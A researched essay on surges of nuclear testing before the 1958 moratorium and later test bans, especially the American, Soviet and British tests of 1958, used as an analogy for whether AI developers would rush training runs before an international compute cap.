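# Nuclear test surges before test bans, and what they suggest about racing ahead of an AI compute cap

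## Nuclear tests, test bans and compute caps

A nuclear test ban is a rule or promise not to set off nuclear explosions. Governments have usually announced bans some time before they took effect, so countries with nuclear weapons knew when they would have to stop testing, or test only underground or only below a certain size. Before some of those dates, they tested much more than usual. The United States, for example, set a record for its number of tests in 1958, when a halt was due at the end of October. Before other dates, countries tested at about their usual rate. The general question is whether those who know a limit is coming rush to do what it will forbid.

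Some researchers propose an international cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train one AI model. Such a cap would need a starting date, which raises the question of whether developers would race to train large models before then. Nobody has tried such a cap, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would behave in the months beforehand. There are seven decades of records on nuclear testing, with a date and some indication of size for most explosions, but anything they suggest about AI is an inference from a different technology.

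### What a nuclear test is for

In a nuclear test, a government explodes a nuclear device to learn from it. Testers mainly want to know the yield, which is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons. Castle Bravo, the largest American test, yielded 15 megatons in 1954, a thousand times as much. Most early tests were atmospheric, meaning the device exploded in the open air and spread radioactive fallout. In an underground test, the device explodes in a tunnel or deep shaft, and the rock normally holds in most of the radioactivity. Governments often group tests into a test series, which they plan and run as one operation. CNN's Lendon (2026) reports in *Good news* that eight countries have conducted a total of 2,055 tests, the last by North Korea in September 2017.

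The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), sorts 1,149 detonations by their main purpose. Of these, 890 tested a device intended for a particular weapon. On 25 May 1953, for example, a 280-millimetre gun in Nevada fired a nuclear shell with a yield of 15 kilotons. Another 100 detonations measured the effects of an explosion on military equipment. In one of these, Diamond Sculls in 1972, radiation from an underground blast travelled 2,000 feet down a pipe to test chambers, and fast-closing doors then shut out the debris.

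A further 88 were safety experiments. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a fire or plane crash could set off. Safety experiments test whether the weapon would then produce little or no nuclear yield. The yield was not always zero, and a device that the Americans tested in January 1956 produced one ton. The remaining detonations were joint tests with Britain, trials of peaceful uses such as digging craters, and a small programme on detecting underground tests.

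Countries also test weapons that are already in service. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, cites a Pentagon handbook that lists confirming suspected faults in fielded weapons as one purpose of testing. Every well-instrumented test also gives designers measurements for checking their calculations and, in later decades, their computer models. Those measurements remain useful after testing stops, because designers can still use them to judge weapons they are no longer allowed to test.

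A ban raises the value of the last permitted tests because it removes the chance to try again. Designers who reach the deadline with an unproven weapon must either shelve it or ask the armed forces to rely on calculations. The CTBTO, which prepares the 1996 treaty for entry into force, says in *Ending Nuclear Test Explosions* that ending such tests makes it harder to upgrade existing arsenals and create more advanced weapons. This implies that an upgrade which passes its test before the ban escapes that limit. Time magazine reported in 1959, a year into the first halt, that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, were uneasy, mostly because the halt was delaying work on compact weapons with less fallout. President Eisenhower extended the halt over their objections.

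A last test is worth more the longer the tester expects the ban to last. Most experiments can wait if the ban will probably collapse within a year, but the final data may have to serve for decades if it is permanent. A test also needs a device, a site and instruments, so a few weeks' warning is little help to a team that has none of them ready. Testing just before an agreement can also anger the other parties, which is a drawback if the tester wants the agreement. A motive to hurry therefore does not by itself produce a surge, which here means more testing before a deadline than the earlier trend and existing plans would have produced.

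### Four limits and their dates

Four limits on testing provide most of the evidence.

- The 1958 moratorium. A moratorium is a declared halt to testing that rests on each state's own word, without a treaty in force. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to withhold all American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, for which his negotiators would be ready on 31 October. The offer depended on the other testing powers accepting such talks in principle and on the Soviet Union not resuming its tests. The American halt began on 31 October, 70 days after the offer. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained on 7 November that Soviet tests were still going on. After an extension of two months the American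 pledge ran out on 31 December 1959. The United States then considered itself free to test but promised, as Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, put it, not to do so "without announcing our intention in advance".

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October, 66 days later. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, the National Archives of the United States explain, provided that they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

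- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT). The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974. It limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after signature. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a fact sheet that the American government issued on the day the limit began, says that at such yields each side could tell an explosion from an earthquake with its own instruments. Neither country had ratified the treaty by then. Each announced separately in 1976 that it would keep to the limit, and the treaty became law only on 11 December 1990, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists.

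- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 and it opened for signature on 24 September. It bans every nuclear explosion in every environment, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer from the Russian newspaper, notes that this includes explosions for peaceful purposes. By August 2026, as Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified. It is still not in force. Forty-four named states must ratify first, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts nine that have not, among them the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

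Only the 1963 treaty was legally binding when its limit began. The 1958 halt was a set of promises, the 1976 yield limit rested on two more promises, and the 1996 treaty has never entered into force. The date of entry into force is therefore a poor guide to when a government would want to hurry. It would want to hurry before the day it expects to have to stop, which may come years before ratification, or without it.

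### Compute caps and grandfathering

Developers train an AI model by running a long calculation that gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run is its training compute. A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. The total depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would together reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore limit that developer to about 29 days of training per model on those chips. Before the cap took effect, the developer could run them for longer, so a longer warning would leave time to train a larger model.

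Whether rushing to finish a training run before a cap is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to models that already exist. Grandfathering means letting models trained before a cap remain in use although they exceed it. For example, two developers might each plan a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with one due to finish a week before the cap and the other a month after it. Under grandfathering, the early developer could sell its model for as long as the cap lasts, while the late one would not be allowed to train an equally capable model with the same methods. A difference of a few weeks would become an advantage of years, though better training methods could narrow it. If developers instead had to withdraw every model above the limit, the early developer would gain only the use of its model until then and whatever it had learned from building it.

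Test bans also contained an implicit form of grandfathering, because they restricted explosions but let countries keep their existing warheads. In his offer of August 1958, Eisenhower described a suspension of tests as neither disarmament nor a limitation of armament. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the 1974 treaty as preventing the testing of new or existing weapons above the threshold. A country could test a large warhead before the limit began and keep it in service afterwards, much as a developer could keep a large model trained before a compute cap.

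### Four questions for each case

A rise in testing just before a ban is hard to interpret because a government may have planned the tests before it knew of any ban. Four questions help to distinguish tests that were already planned from tests prompted by the coming ban.

1. How much notice did the testers have? The notice period runs from the announcement of a limit to the day it takes effect. It was ten weeks in 1958 and almost 21 months for the yield limit of 1974. Informal warning can be longer. President Clinton announced the American decision to negotiate a comprehensive ban in August 1995, thirteen months before he signed it, and by then the United States had already stopped testing for almost three years.

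2. What did they test, and how far did it exceed their earlier plans? The number of tests is only a start. A government may bring forward a shot from the following year, add a new one, or simply finish a series on schedule. Only the first two count as a response to the deadline, and evidence of what the planners intended is often thinner than evidence of what they fired.

3. What did the tests gain? Some proved a weapon that later entered service, and some supplied data for the years without testing. Others may have added little that the testers could not have learned in another way. The answer shows whether the motive to hurry was as strong as the theory suggests.

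4. What happened to the ban? A burst of tests could poison negotiations or provoke a rival into a burst of its own. It could also make the ban possible, if generals and weapons designers dropped their opposition once they had the results they wanted.

### Why counts of tests differ

Published test totals for the same country rarely agree. For the United States, the Department of Energy gives 1,054 tests, *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) gives 1,051, and the Arms Control Association, whose figure Lendon quotes, gives 1,030. The highest and lowest totals differ by 24, probably because the Association credits Britain with the 24 devices that the two countries exploded jointly underground in Nevada.

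Salvos, which are groups of devices that go off almost together, cause larger differences. The 1974 treaty counts underground explosions as one test if they occur within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. Sixty-three American tests contained more than one explosion, which is why the same list has 1,054 tests but 1,149 detonations. The Soviet Union's official 715 tests involved 969 devices, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. That count also leaves out about 100 hydronuclear tests, which use nuclear material but have a design yield of less than one ton. *Database of nuclear tests, USSR/Russia*, by the independent researcher Johnston, marks salvos separately and flags events that the official Russian list omits.

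Secrecy also made the testing race look smaller to the public than it does to historians today. When Eisenhower made his offer in August 1958, Time put the American total at 113 announced explosions. The official list now shows 154 up to that point. Even the U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States nuclear tests, July 1945--December 1991* left out some classified underground tests.

The date given for a test can differ by a day between sources. The official American list uses Greenwich Mean Time and so puts Castle Bravo on 28 February 1954, whereas the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) gives the local date, 1 March. The difference can matter near a deadline, because six in the evening in Nevada is already the next day in Greenwich.

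Comparisons between years are safest within a single list, but even there, a count gives equal weight to tests of very different sizes and purposes. Of the 77 American tests in 1958, 21 were safety experiments. One of these, Venus, had a yield equal to one gram of TNT, while Poplar, a test at Bikini Atoll that July, had a yield of 9.3 megatons.

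## The American tests of 1958

Of the 77 American tests in 1958, 75 belonged to three operations: Hardtack I in the Pacific, Argus over the South Atlantic and Hardtack II in Nevada. The other two were small safety experiments in Nevada early in the year. President Eisenhower had approved 54 of the 77 by 22 August, when he announced that the United States would stop testing on 31 October. He approved the other 23 in the ten weeks that remained. However, officials had expected some kind of halt since at least the spring, so some of the tests they added before August were probably also a response to the expected halt, even though it had no date yet.

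### The plan in January

The Atomic Energy Commission had two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and the University of California Radiation Laboratory at Livermore. The Defense Department told the Commission which weapons the armed forces wanted. On 29 January 1958 the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, asked Eisenhower to approve the year's tests. On 31 January Eisenhower approved the Pacific series but held back Millrace, a small underground series that the Commission wanted to run in Nevada in the autumn. In a second letter that June, the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) summarised the Pacific series as 20 laboratory shots of new devices and five Defense Department shots to measure the effects of explosions. The Commission also wanted to show United Nations observers a bomb with reduced fallout, and it held two shots in reserve in case others went badly.

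In August 1957 Eisenhower had told the Commission to cut its list of about 25 shots to the lowest number that would meet essential defence needs, and to shorten the test period. *Notes from USAEC Meetings (Minutes)* records that on 22 January 1958 Strauss reminded his fellow commissioners of this request and worried that the total was rising again. He attributed the rise to the Defense Department's demand for more and more types of weapon.

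During the planning in 1957, General Loper, who handled atomic energy for the Secretary of Defense, said that his department had to consider that Hardtack might be the last opportunity for large-scale testing. According to *Hardtack I*, a short history from Los Alamos (Meade, 2022), the Commission's weapons division believed that a moratorium, especially one without an end date, could seriously impede technical progress. The January plan is an imperfect baseline for measuring the later rush, because its planners had probably already included some tests out of fear of a ban.

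The pressure to stop grew during the spring. In January the National Security Council had ordered a study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if testing stopped on particular dates. The working group's covering memorandum, *Transmittal of Report* (1958), is dated 28 March. Three days later the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series, announced that it was suspending its tests and asked the others to do the same. Eisenhower's science advisers concluded in April that a ban would be to America's technical advantage and should come as soon as possible after Hardtack.

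The Joint Chiefs opposed a halt, and General Twining passed their views to the Secretary of Defense in a memorandum listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Strauss sought a compromise. On 16 May, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), he suggested announcing before the end of Hardtack that all future tests would be conducted in ways that ensured no fallout. In practice, this would have moved most testing underground.

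### Hardtack I

Hardtack I ran from 28 April to 18 August. The United States fired 35 devices in the series, as many as in all its earlier Pacific operations combined, according to the official history, *Operation Hardtack I* (Gladeck, Gould and colleagues, 1982). Most went off on barges at Enewetak and Bikini, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. Two exploded under water so that the Navy could study the damage to ships, and three exploded at high altitude to show whether nuclear explosions could help to destroy incoming missiles. The series released a total of 35.6 megatons, more than 2,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

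The Defense Department pushed hard for Teak, one of the high-altitude shots, which was due to explode about 250,000 feet above Enewetak in April. In March the commissioners learned that the flash might burn the eyes of anyone within about 350 miles who looked at it, so 2,000 to 4,000 islanders would be at risk. Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who ran the Commission's weapons division, insisted that a smaller warhead would not give the Defense Department the information it required. Strauss accepted that the data were important but questioned the urgency, because the Commission had not known about the project six months earlier.

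They settled the matter by moving Teak and a companion shot, Orange, to Johnston Island, about 700 nautical miles from Hawaii. Defense officials were reluctant to agree. Starbird expected the move to take five or six months, but the task force fired both devices by 12 August, about four months after Eisenhower approved the new site.

The series also grew after it had begun. By 10 June the task force had fired 15 shots, and the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that several of the new devices had "produced very disappointing results". It asked for follow-up tests of these devices, shots based on recent laboratory work, and shots for weapons that the Defense Department wanted early. Eisenhower agreed on 13 June. He had approved 25 scheduled shots in January, and the final total was 35. The failures of the first six weeks were the main reason for the second approval. Meade combines the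 two approvals, writing that Eisenhower reluctantly gave permission for 35 tests.

Testers repeat failed experiments whether or not a ban is coming, so these ten additions are hard to classify. The expected halt did affect how the commissioners judged their chances of approval. When Commissioner John Floberg doubted that Eisenhower would accept more shots and more fallout, Commissioner Harold Vance replied that the President would probably not object, since Hardtack might be the last series. The halt may also have influenced the schedule. Livermore fired its last four devices at Enewetak instead of Bikini, partly because the weather there was slightly better and partly, according to Meade, to finish the series sooner. The final shot, Fig, yielded only 20 tons. It took place four days before Eisenhower's announcement and was the last American test in the Marshall Islands.

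### Argus

Argus consisted of three small nuclear explosions very high above the South Atlantic in late August and early September. Scientists wanted to know whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from such an explosion and spread them around the planet, where they might interfere with radio, radar or missiles. The idea came mainly from Livermore. General Loper brought it to the commissioners on 21 April, and Eisenhower approved the project ten days later.

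Strauss was again uneasy, saying that if the United States tested over international waters, it could hardly object if the Soviet Union did too. Argus went ahead anyway, close to the date Loper had given in April, about 1 September. It had been added to the January plan, but it cannot have been a response to the August announcement, and the notes on the April meetings do not record anyone citing a coming halt as a reason for it.

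### From the June approval to the August announcement

Eisenhower approved Millrace on the same day in June as the extra Pacific shots. The Commission's letter listed five small underground tests to start in late autumn and about eight safety tests. One of the underground tests was of a warhead of less than a kiloton for medium artillery. To guard against a ban, Strauss also wrote that certain Millrace shots were extremely important, and that the government should consider adding them to Hardtack if anything cancelled or postponed Millrace.

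Eisenhower told Strauss that he hoped Millrace could start before Hardtack ended. Starbird then asked the laboratories whether they could finish Millrace by November if they took every necessary shortcut and had unlimited money. The government was thus already trying to bring tests forward two months before the announcement.

On a visit to Ottawa on 10 July, Eisenhower discussed the growing foreign pressure for a halt with John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State. According to *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, by Dulles's assistant Greene (1958), Eisenhower thought a political decision would probably come soon, so he was inclined to tell the Commission to "tack on" to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really needed. The year before, he had asked for as few shots as possible. He may have wanted to make a halt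 easier for the testers to accept, but Greene's short note gives no motive beyond the likely decision.

By now the devices themselves were a bigger obstacle than money or permission. On 14 August Starbird told the commissioners that they could no longer move Millrace shots to the Pacific because the devices would not be ready until October. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting in Geneva since early July to decide whether a network of instruments could detect secret tests. They concluded that it could and finished on 21 August. Eisenhower made his announcement the next day.

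### Ten weeks to the deadline

John McCone, who had replaced Strauss as chairman in July, spoke to Eisenhower on the day of the announcement about which tests the Commission could still carry out. The Defense Department sent its requirements the following day, and McCone and Eisenhower met again on 27 August. McCone (1958) then wrote in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)* that, "in light of the anticipated test suspension", the Commission and the Defense Department had reviewed their needs and found certain shots "essential to the advancement of our weapons technology". The letter is the clearest evidence that the deadline itself caused some of the tests.

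McCone asked for nine weapons tests in Nevada, six of which had been part of the autumn plan, and up to seven underground safety tests. Five of the nine would yield less than a kiloton and the largest 20 kilotons. The Defense Department had also wanted another high-yield test at Enewetak, of a warhead for an intercontinental missile, but McCone and Eisenhower rejected it. Eisenhower approved the rest on 29 August.

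The list soon grew beyond 16. McCone had warned that he would review it again within a week, and the official history, *Operation Hardtack II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), describes a programme of 32 shots. Fourteen of these, six weapons tests and eight safety experiments, came from Millrace. The Commission later added another six, making 38, by which time Millrace had become Hardtack II.

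Sources disagree about when Eisenhower first gave permission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* dates his approval of Millrace to late August and attributes the delay to his wish to protect the disarmament talks. McCone's letter shows that Eisenhower had approved the autumn shots on 13 June and that he approved a larger version in August. The date affects the count because, if the Los Alamos dating were used, all of Hardtack II would look like a reaction to the deadline.

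The testers could expand the series so quickly because some of the work was already under way. Crews had been digging tunnels in Nevada since at least June. Eisenhower's approval that month also covered enough nuclear material for the extra devices. Many of the designs were close to completion. Starbird explained the following January that, with a halt forecast for 31 October, the Commission had radically revised its plans and tried to finalise designs that still needed a few tests.

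The expansion also meant open-air testing. The June plan had put the Millrace shots underground, but tunnels and shafts take time to dig. Of the 37 devices in Hardtack II, 13 exploded underground and 24 on towers, under balloons or on the surface. The added shots therefore account for nearly all the open-air explosions. In May, Strauss had suggested giving up tests of this kind.

### October in Nevada

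The first shot of Hardtack II was on 12 September, three weeks after the announcement. Seven more followed that month, and the other 29 were in October. The pace rose as delays accumulated. On 22 October the testers fired four devices between 5:30 a.m. and 3:40 p.m. According to Ponton and colleagues, three of these were one to three days late.

They fired 17 devices in the nine days from that day to 30 October. The firing times in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997), an unofficial shot-by-shot table, put the last seven within 45 hours. Blanca, the largest of the series at 22 kilotons, exploded in a tunnel at 7 a.m. on 30 October. The last was Titania, a safety experiment on a 25-foot tower, at 12:34 that afternoon.

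One more shot, a weapons test called Adams, was due on 31 October. The armed device hung from a balloon at 1,500 feet through the day and into the night, and shortly after midnight the crew lowered and disarmed it. The laboratory's account does not explain why they had waited. Ponton and colleagues write that calculations had shown the blast would badly damage the nearby town of Indian Springs. Wind and temperature can bend a blast wave towards a town, so the crew may have been waiting for the weather to change. They apparently treated the end of 31 October as the deadline, and Ponton and colleagues date the moratorium from 1 November.

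### Planned tests and added tests

The approvals make it possible to divide the year's tests by the date on which Eisenhower agreed to them.

| Operation | Approved in January | Approved by 22 August | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring safety experiments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hardtack I | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Argus | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hardtack II | 0 | 14 | 37 |
| Total | 27 | 54 | 77 |

The January figure for Hardtack I excludes the reserve shots and the United Nations demonstration, which the Commission later cancelled. The 14 Hardtack II tests in the third column come from Millrace, an underground series. Adams would have been the 38th Hardtack II shot. It was to be detonated under a balloon, so it must have been one of the tests added to those from Millrace.

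On this count, the testers added 23 tests, or 30 per cent of the year's total, after Eisenhower had set a date for testing to stop. Another 27 were approved between February and August. Of those, the 14 Millrace shots were a version of tests the Commission had wanted since January, so only the ten extra Pacific tests and the three Argus tests were new. The 1958 surge comprises 23 tests under a strict definition, or 36 under a generous one that includes these 13.

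Even some of the 23 tests might have happened without the deadline. The Commission had been planning another operation, Trumpet, for the spring of 1959, and some of the devices it rushed to Nevada may have come from that programme. If testing would otherwise have continued, the deadline only brought forward the tests of those devices.

The added tests were also very small. The 37 Hardtack II shots together released 45.8 kilotons, roughly an eighth of one per cent of the energy of Hardtack I. Eisenhower had rejected the one large test that the Defense Department requested after the announcement, and Nevada was in any case too close to towns for megaton explosions. The late rush therefore looks far larger when measured by number of tests than by total yield.

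### What the rush bought

Most of the Hardtack II tests were meant to make small nuclear weapons safe and reliable. In earlier weapons, crews could keep the nuclear core apart from the high explosive until they needed the bomb. The new weapons had the core permanently sealed inside, which made them smaller and quicker to use but also made a nuclear accident more likely. The safety experiments in this series were therefore one-point tests, in which testers detonated the explosive at a single point, as a fire or crash might.

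According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, designs that gave the full yield often failed the safety test, and changes to make them safe often made the explosion far weaker than planned. At least ten shots in the series tested one small Los Alamos device, which later became the W54 warhead. The first safety test, Otero, yielded 38 tons on 12 September. Los Alamos repeated it on 17 and 21 September, and the yield fell to 15 tons and then 1.5 tons, which was still too high.

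Full-power tests of similar devices did no better at first. Mora and Lea were each expected to yield at least 9 kilotons but yielded 2 and 1.4. The laboratory's first success came on 22 October, when Socorro yielded 6 kilotons, within a revised forecast of 5 to 9. If the halt had begun ten days earlier, on 21 October, the designers would have entered it without a successful full-power test of this warhead.

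Livermore had a similar experience with the W47, the warhead for the Navy's new Polaris submarine missile. A hydrogen bomb contains a smaller fission bomb, the primary, which sets off the rest. Two versions of the W47 primary fizzled on 22 October. One of them, Wrangell, yielded 115 tons instead of at least 5 kilotons. A related device worked on 26 October, yielding 4.9 kilotons. In the Blanca test on the last day, Livermore fired an alternative primary inside a mock-up of a complete hydrogen weapon, and the yield slightly exceeded the forecast of 20 kilotons. Livermore also successfully tested Logan, a missile-defence warhead that weighed less than 30 kilograms.

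The Army got less than it hoped for from tests of its smallest weapon, the Davy Crockett, a 16-kilogram device that soldiers were to fire from a light launcher. For the first test, Hamilton, on 15 October, the Defense Department prepared 11 experiments and put pigs and mice into foxholes and armoured vehicles to study the effects on troops. The bomb yielded 1.2 tons instead of the expected 20 to 50. A second test, Humboldt, yielded 7.8 tons on 29 October. Because the testers had left room for a second attempt, they got some data on a stronger explosion before the halt.

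The underground work may have been the most useful result in the long run. The United States had carried out its first contained underground nuclear explosion only a year earlier, and Hardtack II made the method routine. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, had argued for underground testing since the spring because he thought a future agreement might allow nothing else, and the country would then need experience with it. In April Starbird had agreed that the work was urgent, but he did not want the Commission to seem to be hurrying because of a disarmament agreement. He also wanted officials elsewhere to understand that underground tests could not do everything that open-air tests could.

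### What the rush cost

Many of the devices failed. Nuclear Weapon Archive classes seven of the 19 weapons tests as fizzles and describes others as below expectations. Of the 18 safety experiments, it marks nine as failures and six as successes, and does not clearly classify the other three. The schedule did not cause all of these failures. Hardtack I also had disappointing results, including two shots with no yield. A failed safety test also at least shows designers that a weapon is dangerous. But the deadline left little time to work out what had gone wrong. Chavez, a safety test, failed on 27 October with three days left, a day after a similar device tested at full power had given a weak result.

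Nevada received little fallout for the number of shots. Hardtack II released about 3.1 million curies of radioactive iodine, which can collect in the thyroid and cause cancer. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, this was about 5 per cent of the amount from the previous Nevada series, in 1957. Little of it travelled far downwind, and the website, drawing on a National Cancer Institute study, puts the odds at 20 to 1 against even one additional cancer case.

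The small size of the bombs explains much of this. The open-air shots totaled only 18.5 kilotons, a quarter of the yield of a single large test the year before. The underground shots also released radioactive material. Crews left several shafts open at the top, so the explosions threw jets of glowing gas into the air. Blanca, fired almost a thousand feet down, still vented a radioactive cloud that rose to 7,700 feet.

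The Pacific series was worse for participants. On 14 May fallout from a test at Bikini reached the base islands at Enewetak and continued for about 60 hours, giving some staff up to 1.5 roentgens, against a limit of 5 for the whole operation. The highest recorded dose in Hardtack I was 12.41 roentgens. In Nevada, Ponton and colleagues found 16 participants with more than 3 rem, nine of whom had exceeded their permitted limit. These doses resulted from testing in general, and the records do not show how many a slower programme would have avoided.

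A less visible problem was that designers entered the moratorium with little evidence about some weapons. For example, a version of the original W47 primary yielded 115 tons in a safety test on 14 October, more than ten times the upper end of the forecast. A similar device, tested in Titania on 30 October, yielded the equivalent of about 200 kilograms of TNT, and the testers declared it safe. Yet Ponton and colleagues write that these experiments were meant to develop weapons that would yield less than four pounds in an accident, about a hundredth of that amount. The alternative primary had an equally mixed record, since a device similar to Blanca had fizzled in the same week. With more time, Livermore could have repeated these tests to find out which results were typical.

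The W47 went to sea on Polaris submarines in 1960. Engineers later found that a mechanical safety device in many of the warheads could fail and keep them from exploding properly. The designers had added the device during the moratorium, when they could not test a redesigned primary, so the defect resulted at least as much from the moratorium as from the hurry before it. Still, the defect shows that a last-minute test series could prove a weapon worked once but could not reveal problems that would appear after several years in service.

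## The Soviet and British tests of 1958

The Soviet Union and Britain also tested heavily in the months before the American halt. The official Russian count, which Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, gives 34 Soviet tests in 1958, up from 16 in 1957. Nineteen of the 34 were in the Arctic between 30 September and 25 October. Britain carried out five tests, including its largest ever. Soviet planners had probably begun preparing the autumn series before Eisenhower announced the 31 October deadline on 22 August, so the deadline better explains how closely they packed the tests together than why they held the series.

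### The spring tests and the suspension of 31 March

The Soviet Union tested its largest bombs at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, where it exploded five devices in the air between 23 February and 21 March 1958. The individual yields listed in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) add up to about 3.3 megatons. The Soviet Union also tested elsewhere. By 22 March the Atomic Energy Commission had announced six Soviet tests in nine days, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Atom Tests by Soviet* (Press, 1958).

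American officials expected the Soviet Union to suspend testing once its intensive series was over. The State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles* shows Dulles passing on credible reports that it would. He thought Eisenhower should do something comparable, such as announcing that the coming summer's series would be the last of his presidency. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles put the idea to a meeting of senior officials and told them that intelligence analysts thought the Soviet announcement might be two or three days away. Eisenhower made no such promise that spring.

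The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed the suspension on 31 March. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (Sands, Norris and Cochran, 1986) dates the last test before the decree to 22 March. The Soviet Union therefore lost little at first by stopping, since its designers needed time to study their results and prepare new devices anyway. To follow at once, the United States would have had to cancel Hardtack I, a test series that it had been planning since 1957 and that was due to start four weeks after the decree.

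On 8 April, Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called it peculiar that the Soviet Union should promise to stop testing just after "a series of tests of unprecedented intensity". He also pointed out that the Soviet government had reserved the right to test again if the United States went ahead with Hardtack. Everyone knew that it would, so the condition for ending the Soviet halt was about to be met when the halt was announced.

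The Soviet government gave a different account in a document that the United Nations circulated. It argued that it had been proposing an immediate end to tests since May 1955 and that the Western governments had evaded the obligation on various pretexts. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can want a ban and still time its proposal to suit its own laboratories.

### Who would be ahead on the day

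American officials also judged a possible halt by when it would begin. A study the National Security Council ordered in January assumed that all testing would stop on 1 September 1958. The Central Intelligence Agency contributed a 16-page paper on how such a halt would affect Soviet weapons. That paper, dated 18 March, remains classified in the State Department's edition of the study, which includes *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958). But the study's main report used the agency's estimates, and the Council was due to hear the report on 3 April, three days after the Soviet announcement.

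In the report, a National Security Council working group under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead at the end of 1958. The group thought Soviet warheads would probably meet most of the country's main military needs, but that the Soviet Union would lack lighter warheads and a weapon of about 20 megatons unless it tested the necessary designs before then. For example, the group said American analysts would not credit the Soviet Union with a 1,000-pound high-yield warhead unless it successfully tested one in 1958.

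The group expected both sides to end up with similar weapons if they kept testing indefinitely, because physics limits the yield designers can get from a given weight. Soviet designers had further to go and would probably improve faster after 1958, which was an argument for stopping while the United States was ahead. But the group also considered it undesirable, and practically impossible, to stop before the end of Hardtack.

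The members could not agree on whether a halt would help the United States overall. The United States needed more from its warheads than the Soviet Union did. For example, it wanted a submarine missile with twice the range, which required a lighter warhead. Small nuclear weapons were perhaps also more valuable to the United States, because it had to offset the Soviet bloc's advantage in manpower. In comments kept among Atomic Energy Commission documents, the Defense Department accepted the technical forecasts but called it untenable to assume that further testing mattered more to the Soviet Union. According to another Atomic Energy Commission document, Strauss thought the country could still stockpile warheads for its long- and medium-range missiles even if testing stopped for two years from September.

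The evidence on Soviet calculations is less direct. The Soviet government's choice of a March date is consistent with the same kind of reasoning, since a halt then would have frozen the competition after the Soviet series and before the American one. Another series before a lasting ban would also have been valuable to Soviet designers, given the Soviet gaps that the working group listed.

### Nineteen tests in 26 days

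The Soviet Union returned to Novaya Zemlya on 30 September, 39 days after Eisenhower's announcement, and exploded two devices of about a megaton each. Over the next 25 days it tested 17 more. The table, based on the list by Khalturin and colleagues, covers only explosions in the air at that site.

| Period | Tests | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 1957 | 2 | 4.5 |
| February–March 1958 | 5 | 3.3 |
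| 30 September–25 October 1958 | 19 | 12.8 |

Six of the autumn tests yielded a megaton or more, and the largest yielded 2.9 megatons. Others yielded only 2 to 15 kilotons. Two devices, tested on 19 and 25 October, failed almost completely. Together, the autumn tests yielded more than a third as much as Hardtack I and about 280 times as much as Hardtack II. Soviet tests accounted for a large majority of the energy released by nuclear testing in the last weeks before the deadline.

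Most bombs tested in the air at Novaya Zemlya came from an airbase about 1,000 kilometres away on the Kola Peninsula. A commission in Moscow chose the type and yield of each device, and its head, who was usually at the test site, set the final time according to the weather. On each of four days that autumn, the crews fired two devices. When two tests were less than 48 hours apart, they held the second on the archipelago's other coast, facing the Kara Sea. Using both coasts may have let them test faster than a single firing area would have allowed.

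The United States monitored the series with stations around the Soviet Union that detected pressure waves in the air and tremors in the ground, and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. According to the technical appendix to Lay's memorandum, the system could identify at least 90 per cent of Soviet air tests of 10 kilotons or more, but only about 30 per cent of those as small as 3 kilotons. The list by Sands and colleagues, which relies heavily on Western announcements, lacks the three smallest successful tests of the series, at 9, 5.5 and 2 kilotons. Anyone following the race in the newspapers in 1958 would have undercounted the Soviet tests as well as the American ones.

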